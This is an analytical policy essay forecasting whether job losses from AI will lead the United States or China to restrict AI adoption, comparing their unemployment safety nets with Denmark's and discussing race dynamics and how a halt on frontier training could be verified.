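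The patient group, which includes Narayanan and Acemoglu, expects the change to take several decades. Its members think limiting AI's development or spread would be premature and would probably backfire. The excited group expects AI to create more work than it destroys. Among its members, the investor Marc Andreessen trusts markets to make this happen, while the economist David Autor thinks it depends on policy.

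Part of the patient group's case is out of date. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects. In March 2026, the best system matched human professionals on only 4.17% of tasks. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% by November.

Their argument about adoption has held up better. Only 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus. Tawil notes that manufacturers took more than forty years to redesign their factories around electricity.

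### How many jobs forecasters expect to go

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts and others, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. That figure is probably too low now, since the survey ended before most of 2026's advances.

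The economists expected an unemployment rate of only 6% even with rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That is well below the 8.5% that would trigger benefits under Senator Wyden's bill. But people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a government watching only the unemployment rate could miss much of the damage. The economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to about 59% by 2030 with rapid progress, compared with 61.5% with slow progress. The gap between the two scenarios is roughly 6 million people. Erik Hurst, an economist polled by the Kent Clark Center, says that labour-displacing technologies have historically reduced participation rather than raised unemployment.

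Near-term forecasts are calm. A panel convened by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) in the middle of the year expected unemployment of about 4.4% from the end of 2026 to mid-2027, and the actual rate in November was lower, at 4%. Metaculus forecasters see a much wider range of outcomes later on:

| US outcome | Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment compared with 2025 | 2030 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% |
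| | 2035 | −11.3% | −2.2% | +4.5% |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 2030 | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| | 2035 | 7.9% | 10.5% | 13.6% |
| Long-term unemployment | 2030 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| | 2035 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The lower quartile for 2035 implies a one-in-four chance of losing at least 18 million jobs. Official projections, which Metaculus treats as a baseline with little effect from AI, show employment growing by about 3% over the next decade. Only 61 people contributed to the 2035 employment forecast. Some of them mentioned that regulation or a public backlash might slow AI, so their numbers already include some chance that governments will act. Without that chance, the forecast losses would presumably be larger.

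### Forecasts of what governments will do

McGuire predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites polling in which 26% of voters felt positively about AI and 46% negatively. He considers both near-zero federal regulation and a "draconian pause" in development politically unsustainable. He is probably right about both, but this rules out very little, because almost anything Congress might do would fall between those extremes.

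Commentators on China disagree more sharply. Michael Schuman argues in The Atlantic that unrest may force the Communist Party to slow AI. Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan could bring huge growth and also accelerate social unrest. Thorbecke (2026) says in *China Is Planning for AI's Job Shock. America Isn't* that Beijing is trying to avert a political problem, not to slow AI. She adds that officials have reportedly begun warning employers, particularly technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopt AI.

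If firms obey, those warnings would themselves slow adoption, because a company that can't lay off workers has less reason to automate. These writers mainly disagree about whether the Party would go further and give up its adoption targets, and none of them gives a probability or a date for that.

The most careful published forecast of government restrictions concerns safety. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as a restriction under the survey's question because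 Anthropic had already released the models.

Prediction markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, have covered taxes and bans more directly. In May 2026, one showed a 37% chance that some country with more than a million people would enact a tax on robots, AI systems or automation by the end of 2027. A tax on AI companies would not count, nor would a reduced tax credit like South Korea's. Another market, *Will a country ban advanced AI systems before 2027?*, stood at 20%. It requires a legal ban on general-purpose models, and licensing rules don't count. Only about six people had traded on the first market and about five on the second, so two or three people with strong opinions could have set either probability.

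More than 250 people have traded on *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, a question on the real-money prediction market Polymarket. But a moratorium "anywhere in the United States" would resolve it to yes, so even a price close to certainty would be weak evidence that a national halt is likely.

Forecasters also doubt that governments will compensate displaced workers. Nearly 72% of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey supported a retraining programme for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming policy. If they are right, workers who lose their jobs may demand restrictions on AI because governments have offered them no other help.

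### Testing the reasons not to slow down

#### External threat

In September 2026, China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the regime's security. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing nonetheless dismissed American calls to slow AI development. Evidently, officials who think AI could endanger their rule still want to develop it. Foreign competition matters much less for taxis and other local services.

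#### Profits

Companies that profit from AI can outspend displaced workers, and their money has the most influence when they oppose broad limits that would affect all of them. But some of the industry's richest figures would accept a slight delay. In August 2026, Bill Gates again proposed a tax that would slightly slow the shift away from human labour and pay for retraining and a safety net (Fortune, 2026). He would exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper. Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, had called the idea "protectionism against progress" in 2017.

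Such a tax would also be hard to write. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs a conservative think tank, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* what would count as one robot. Tax laws often use arbitrary definitions, and a legislature could write one here, but companies would then redesign their systems to avoid the tax.

#### Public finances

US government debt has reached $40 trillion, which makes faster growth very attractive. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected rapid AI progress to make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast. But governments collect much of their revenue from taxes on wages. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) warns that highly capable AI could erode the tax base, and proposes a surcharge on each use of a model. A finance ministry losing income tax revenue would have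 good reason to adopt the surcharge and then, as with Senator Kelly's fund, to want AI to keep bringing in money.

#### Ageing

China's shrinking working-age population is a good reason to automate in the long run, but a weak reason to replace office workers now. Many young Chinese are already out of work, and accounting graduates don't want the jobs that retiring builders leave.

China may nevertheless have more time than the United States before AI affects most of its workers. A rough calculation in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* puts the share of workers whose jobs require physical presence at 72% in China and 47% in the United States. Today's models mainly threaten desk work, so the greater danger for Beijing will come when robots improve.

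#### Quiet losses

Graduates who can't find work have no employer to strike against and may never learn that AI is why they weren't hired. This is probably the main reason American politicians have done so little so far.

Chinese officials fear collective action, so two hundred people dismissed on the same day may influence them more than thousands of vacancies that firms never advertise. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a programmer in Beijing who lost his job, along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked that question. Semafor reported in July 2026 that China had already seen scattered labour unrest related to AI.

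### Conditional forecasts to the end of 2030

The probabilities below are judgements, informed by the history and surveys above but not calculated from them. A restriction counts only if officials say, or well-sourced reporting shows, that protecting jobs is a main reason for it.

| Restriction adopted by the end of 2030 | US, mild job losses | US, severe job losses | China, mild job losses | China, severe job losses |
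|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kept out of an occupation, or capped there, for at least six months by a national, state or provincial authority | 85% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| A national limit on replacing workers with AI in most industries | 2% | 12% | 4% | 20% |
| A national halt or cap on training more capable models for at least six months | 1% | 5% | Under 1% | 2% |
| A cut in military use | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

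A tax counts as an economy-wide limit if it takes at least a quarter of what firms save by automating. Job losses count as "severe" in the United States if unemployment averages at least 8% over six months, and in China if protests over AI and jobs occur in at least five provinces within a year. Protests are a better test than unemployment in China because its statistics bureau has suspended awkward unemployment figures before.

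The chance of severe job losses by 2030 is perhaps 15% in the United States and 20% in China. In the United States, an economy-wide limit on AI has an estimated 12% chance if those losses occur and 2% if they don't, so its overall chance is about 3.5% (0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 12%). In China, the estimates are 20% and 4%, so the overall chance is about 7% (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%).

The figures for single occupations are high because governments in both countries have already kept robotaxis off some roads, at least partly in response to drivers' anger. The figures for an economy-wide limit are higher for China because the Party doesn't need to win over an independent legislature. Party thinking is also moving toward such a limit. Stephen G. notes that in November 2025 the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, discussed legislation to manage job displacement. In the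 United States, President Trump could veto any such limit while he remains in office.

The low figures for frontier development exclude slowdowns that job losses cause indirectly. Voters who had lost their jobs might support a politician who wanted to slow AI for safety reasons, and the resulting law might never mention employment. The probability of a slowdown for any reason is therefore much higher than the figures in the table.

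Several observations should raise the American figures:

- Employment falls among experienced workers in exposed occupations, not just among recent graduates.
- The share of people aged 25 to 54 who are working or looking for work drops while the economy is growing.
- Republicans co-sponsor a tax on automation, or a state limits how many workers a firm may replace.

A recovery in graduate hiring would lower them, and so would a working system of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have had to take worse jobs.

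For China, the most informative sign would be officials refusing a licence because of the new employment risk assessments. A compulsory notice period before AI layoffs would also raise the estimates, and they would rise a great deal if the State Council abandoned its AI adoption targets. They would fall if robotaxis spread through central Wuhan without restrictions.

None of these signs would much change the estimated odds of a slowdown in frontier development. Those odds should rise if a leading presidential candidate in 2028 promises to halt training to protect jobs, or if Washington and Beijing agree on limits that each can verify.

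## How unequal resilience changes competition between states

On the estimates above, an economy-wide limit on AI by 2030 is about twice as likely in China as in the United States. If only one country slowed down, the other could pull ahead in using AI. Carl Benedikt Frey thinks China is more likely to fall behind because it does so little for people who lose their jobs.

### Frey's case for insurance

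Frey thinks heavy job displacement could reverse the advantage that authoritarian states seem to have in deploying disruptive technology. In The Korea Times, he describes the view that such a state can be a "deployment machine" that overrides workers' objections, while a democracy has to deal with elections and unions. Workers who expect to lose their income along with their jobs have a strong reason to resist the technology. If they trust the state to replace most of that income and help them find other work, they have less reason to resist, and the government has less reason to slow the technology down. Social insurance could therefore speed up deployment, even though critics usually say the taxes that fund it slow innovation.

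Frey's historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. There is little evidence that his main example, the Old Poor Law, protected machines. He also writes that craft guilds delayed China's industrialisation by two centuries, far more than the record of silk factories and railways supports.

Present-day comparisons are mixed. Denmark fits his argument well. Eurostat reports that about 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, the highest share in the EU and roughly twice the average. But OECD's *Social policy* lists South Korea, the heaviest user of factory robots, among the members that spend 15% of GDP or less on social programmes. Singapore has one of the world's highest rates of AI use and had no regular unemployment benefit until 2025. A country can evidently adopt technology quickly without much insurance, at least while most people who lose a job can find another.

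### Checking the figures

Frey's figure of about 10% of GDP for China's public social spending looks right. China's social insurance funds, which pay for most pensions, medical insurance and unemployment benefits, spent nearly 10 trillion yuan in 2023, or almost 8% of GDP. Poverty relief and other public health spending would bring the total to about 10%. The OECD average was 21% in 2022, according to Healthcare Business International's *Covid led to massive boost in social spending*.

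Total social spending is a poor guide to how a country treats displaced workers, because most of it goes to pensions and health care. The United States spent about 23% of GDP in 2022 and Denmark about 26%, yet an American who loses her job gets far less help than a Dane. Americans also rely far more than most on private social spending, which was 12.8% of GDP in 2021, compared with an OECD average of 3.5%, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. Much of that is health insurance, which many workers get through an employer and can lose along with the job.

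The share of unemployed people who receive benefits is a better test. Zhu, in *China's unemployment rate is 5%*, reports that 5.57 million people in China were drawing unemployment benefits at the end of 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives 475 million urban workers and an urban unemployment rate of 5.1%, which implies about 25.5 million unemployed people. Benefits therefore reached about 22% of them, up from the 14.4% that an economist cited in Caixin's *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Slips Into Deficit as Jobless Claims Rise* (2026) gave for 2023. The average for high-income countries is 56.1%, according to the ILO, the UN's labour agency.

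The United States does hardly better than China on this measure. Americans claimed 1.87 million weekly unemployment payments in mid-July 2026, according to the US Department of Labor, equal to about a quarter of the roughly 7 million people unemployed. Denmark is harder to compare because its labour survey counts many students looking for part-time work as unemployed, but roughly three in four Danish workers belong to an unemployment fund.

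| | China | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public social spending | About 10% of GDP | About 23% of GDP | About 26% of GDP |
| Reach of unemployment benefits | About 22% of the urban unemployed | About 25% of the unemployed | Roughly three in four workers have insurance |
| Usual payment | Below the local minimum wage | $492 a week on average | Up to 90% of former pay, with a cap |
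| Longest normal duration | 24 months | 26 weeks in most states | Two years |

Frey's argument implies that Denmark has a clear advantage over both the United States and China, but that the United States has only a small one over China. Frey partly concedes this, noting that American unemployment insurance reaches a shrinking share of the unemployed. Neither large power's unemployment insurance does much for graduates who can't find a first job, because they haven't paid in, and AI seems to be hurting these graduates first.

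China's social safety net failed a severe test in the first quarter of 2020. The pandemic put tens of millions of people out of work or on furlough, but the number receiving unemployment benefits rose by only 20,000, according to *COVID-19 and China's social safety net* (2020).

China could afford to support more of its unemployed. *China's Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (Caixin, 2026) reports that the fund ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan in 2025, after payments to the unemployed rose by 34.2% to 161.6 billion yuan. But those payments came to only 0.12% of GDP, and reaching 56% of the urban unemployed at the same rate of payment would cost about 0.3%. Mass displacement would cost much more, but in ordinary times Xi's dislike of welfare is probably a bigger obstacle than money. His position may be open to debate within the Party. In June 2026 the economist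 Cai Fang used the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper to call for wider coverage and easier eligibility, according to *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026).

For many Chinese workers, gig work is the practical safety net. A manager who loses his job can start driving for a ride-hailing platform, which doesn't lay drivers off when business is slow. Instead, each driver waits longer and earns less. Zhu cites an unofficial estimate that the number of people in such flexible work grew from 200 million in 2021 to 280 million in 2025. Robotaxis and delivery robots would put drivers out of work and remove this fallback for everyone else, which makes officials' caution about them easier to understand.

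### How flexicurity works

Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Salaried employees get one to six months' notice, depending on how long they have worked there, and compensation for unfair dismissal is usually modest.

The second part is unemployment insurance. Workers pay into a fund, which the state subsidises heavily. A member who loses his job can receive up to 90% of his former pay for up to two years. The benefit has a cap, around 21,000 kroner a month in 2025 (about $3,200), so a well-paid programmer gets much less than 90%.

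The third part is helping people find new work and pressing them to do so. Job centres and the funds arrange interviews and training, and people who refuse suitable work can lose their benefit. Denmark has long spent a larger share of GDP on such programmes than almost any other rich country.

Denmark's unemployment funds suit job losses from AI because they only have to confirm that a member is out of work and looking for a job. Under Senator Wyden's bill, an official would have to establish why the job disappeared.

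The system depends on other employers hiring. If AI reduced the demand for clerks everywhere, retraining would help less and many people would use up their two years of benefits. A government under pressure can also cut the insurance. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Denmark reduced the maximum benefit period from four years to two.

### Reasons to doubt that welfare decides

People with good insurance may still want protection from a new competitor, because unemployment pay replaces only some of their lost income and none of the job's status. Frey holds up Denmark as the model, yet Uber left the country in 2017 after a new taxi law required fare meters and seat sensors, which its drivers' cars didn't have. Supporters of the law talked about fair competition and tax, but it also protected taxi businesses. In the OECD's survey of 27 countries, 53% of Danes wanted their government to do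 more for their economic security, which was the lowest share of any country but still a majority.

Coercion may also work better than Frey allows. It is easiest where losses are scattered, since a graduate who never gets an interview doesn't require a police response. Censors can also keep local protests from spreading nationally. Frey argues that repression lasts only while living standards are rising. China's state-sector layoffs are consistent with both views, because the government jailed organisers while the economy was growing quickly.

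Chinese people also seem more willing to accept AI. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, cites polling in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Qian doubts this is simple enthusiasm. She argues that people learned from the layoffs of the 1990s that they had no choice but to adapt. Such resignation could still give the government several years to deploy AI, but it would help little if living standards began to fall.

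Growth can take the place of welfare if it creates jobs that displaced workers can do. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026) reports that China's economy grew by 5% in 2025 and that the IMF projects 4.5% for 2026, which are high rates by rich-country standards. But it also attributes part of China's slow consumer spending to the weak safety net, because households save in case something goes wrong. The weak safety net therefore reduces the growth that is supposed to make up for it.

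A more basic disagreement is whether China's caution is a weakness. *The Next Great Transformation*, an essay in The Ideas Letter by Jeremy Shapiro of the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes this caution as a deliberate choice to use AI first where workers are scarce. He thinks a state is stronger when it can control how fast a technology spreads, and that the United States risks a backlash by doing so little to cushion people from its effects. But he worries that China's controls rest on discipline rather than consent and could fail suddenly. A short essay on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems goes further than Shapiro and argues that both China and Europe have the long-term advantage over America.

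Frey and Shapiro agree that absorbing displacement matters more than most people who discuss an AI race suggest. They disagree about whether slowing down now makes a country lose its position or prevents a worse interruption later. No country has yet had enough AI displacement to settle the question.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the technology would let any country raise its AI adoption by 10 percentage points a year, and that each point displaces 0.2% of workers. A country that adopted AI at full speed would displace 2% of its workers a year.

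If each point of adoption causes 0.2% disruption, a state that can tolerate 1.5% disruption a year can adopt 7.5 points a year. A more cautious state that can tolerate only 0.8% can adopt 4. After five years, the tolerant state has reached 37.5 points and the cautious one 20. At the same pace, the cautious state would need another 4.4 years to reach 37.5.

| Change to the example | Tolerant state after five years | Cautious state after five years | Gap |
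|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Relief raises the cautious state's limit to 1.2% at once | 37.5 | 30 | 7.5 |
| The same relief takes two years to set up | 37.5 | 26 | 11.5 |
| Repression raises the cautious state's limit to 1.6% | 37.5 | 40 | −2.5 |
| Repression does so for three years, then unrest stops new adoption | 37.5 | 24 | 13.5 |
| A backlash stops new adoption in the tolerant state after three years | 22.5 | 20 | 2.5 |
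| Each point displaces only 0.11% in the cautious state | 37.5 | 36.4 | 1.1 |
| The cautious state exempts its frontier laboratories | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 |

Repression puts the cautious state slightly ahead if it works for all five years. If it fails after three, the state ends up only 4 points better off than if it had stayed cautious, and it also faces unrest. The backlash in the tolerant state, which Shapiro worries about in America, removes most of the gap.

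The 0.11% reflects China's smaller share of desk workers, 28% compared with 53% in the United States by ChinaTalk's rough calculation. If today's AI mainly displaces those workers, each point of adoption might eliminate about half as large a share of jobs in China as in the United States. China could then be much less tolerant of job losses than the United States and still adopt AI almost as fast.

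Exempting the laboratories doesn't change the gap in adoption, but it lets the cautious state keep up in building new models. Better models wouldn't automatically speed up adoption in either state. If they raised the technical limit from 10 points a year to 15, the two states would still adopt at 7.5 and 4 points a year, because job losses already hold them below the limit. Only models that displaced fewer people per point of adoption, or made relief more affordable, would speed them up.

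These limits probably don't constrain states yet. Even if AI had caused the whole fall in American white-collar employment since April 2023, the loss would be only about 0.1% of all jobs a year, far below what the cautious state in the example tolerates.

### When slower adoption costs a state its position

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology (one with uses in most industries) more widely. Inventing the technology or leading its most prominent industry matters less. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely.

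If Ding is right, a gap in adoption could change the balance of power, but it would have to last. Suppose complete adoption would make an economy 25% larger. A gap of 17.5 percentage points would then be worth about 4.4% of GDP, or roughly one year of Chinese growth at the IMF's projected rate. Five years of caution about taxis wouldn't be enough to change the balance of power, though thirty years across most industries might be. Ding attributes differences in diffusion to how many engineers a country trains, so he offers little direct support for Frey's claim about welfare.

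Other analysts think having the most capable models will matter more than having many firms that use AI. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, a small lead could grow quickly, and a state with the best models might gain a military advantage before ordinary businesses change much.

Economists at the Hoover Institution warn that slowing AI would help rivals, because businesses and armies use the same tools. They compare a cautious America to nineteenth-century China, which resisted railways and then lost wars. But armies need railways to move troops, and they lose much less when a city refuses robotaxis, mainly some engineering experience with driverless vehicles. Restrictions on factory automation would be more dangerous, since a country at war needs to make drones and shells quickly. So far, China's rules don't restrict most factory automation.

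Ding's view seems more useful for predicting economic strength over several decades, while the frontier view seems more useful for a crisis in the next few years. A government that accepts both views can protect some local jobs and still fund its laboratories, which is roughly what China is doing.

### Selling abroad what workers oppose at home

A state can also let its companies deploy AI in other countries while it holds them back at home. In November 2025 the Chinese company WeRide began carrying paying Uber passengers in fully driverless cars in Abu Dhabi. Most taxi drivers there are migrants who can't vote and whose right to stay usually depends on having work. When robotaxis replace them, much of the loss falls on families in countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, and the local government has little to fear from the job losses.

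Operating abroad helps a company more than it helps its home country. WeRide earns revenue and learns how its cars cope with real traffic, but the cheaper rides go to people in Abu Dhabi. Foreign governments can also shut the company out. American rules adopted in January 2025 ban Chinese software in connected cars from the 2027 model year, on national security grounds.

Exports can make protection at home easier to sustain, because a company with growing foreign sales has less reason to fight a domestic limit.

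### What a rival's slowdown does to the race

If one state expects its rival to slow down, it might race less hard itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) shows why, using a model in which teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, and more care slows the team down but reduces the chance of disaster if it wins.

When two teams know each other's position, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by its enmity towards the other team, capped at 1. A lead of 1 is just enough for the leader to be fully cautious without falling behind. Enmity ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, for a team that thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome is 40%. If the rival slows and the lead doubles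 to 0.4, that chance rises to 80%.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a state that has fallen behind may take bigger risks to catch up, so a wider gap doesn't always make a race safer. If limits on deployment weaken China's economic position, its leaders might push their laboratories harder to make up for it.

Both models are about development, and slower deployment in offices doesn't directly widen a laboratory's lead. An American official would be wrong to take China's October guidelines as a sign that Chinese laboratories were slowing. The official might then relax when they shouldn't, or decide that this was the moment to race for a permanent lead.

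### Could both sides slow down together?

Governments have tried before to protect workers jointly. In 1919 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention limiting industrial work to eight hours a day, partly so that no country would lose trade by treating its workers better. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Britain and Germany did the same, and neither did. Although the countries agreed on the aim, each worried that others would undercut it.

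Neither government needs an agreement to protect local work such as taxi driving. An agreement would matter more for work that crosses borders, such as software and customer support, but the two powers would also need India, the Philippines and many other countries to join. Shapiro doubts that even close allies would keep to such limits on AI, since each would fear losing investment and talent. He suggests that states make access to their own large markets conditional on meeting social obligations, which would give them something to enforce.

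Checking compliance with a limit on deployment would be very hard. Inspectors would have to know how millions of firms use software and which workers would have had jobs without it. They couldn't rely on official unemployment figures, because China has suspended them before.

A limit on training frontier models would be easier to check, because this training takes place in a small number of very large data centres. The two governments would need to declare those sites, account for the advanced chips in them and let inspectors confirm what the chips were doing. Satellite images and electricity use could help reveal undeclared sites. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model they are training, so inspectors could compare the copies with the developer's records.

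Even this would leave gaps. Laboratories now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers does. If the agreement let businesses keep using existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish that use from training. Better methods would also let a laboratory do more with fewer chips, so any threshold would need regular revision.

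Military use would be even harder to verify, because an inspector can't tell what software a drone runs by looking at it, and neither army would readily hand over the code. An agreement could exclude military use and still limit the training of new models, provided it covered the armed forces' own data centres.

Shared fear of job losses pushes the two governments to restrict deployment, which each can mostly do alone. It therefore gives them little reason to agree to halt training, the one agreement they might be able to verify. They would need another motive to do that, such as fear of losing control of AI.
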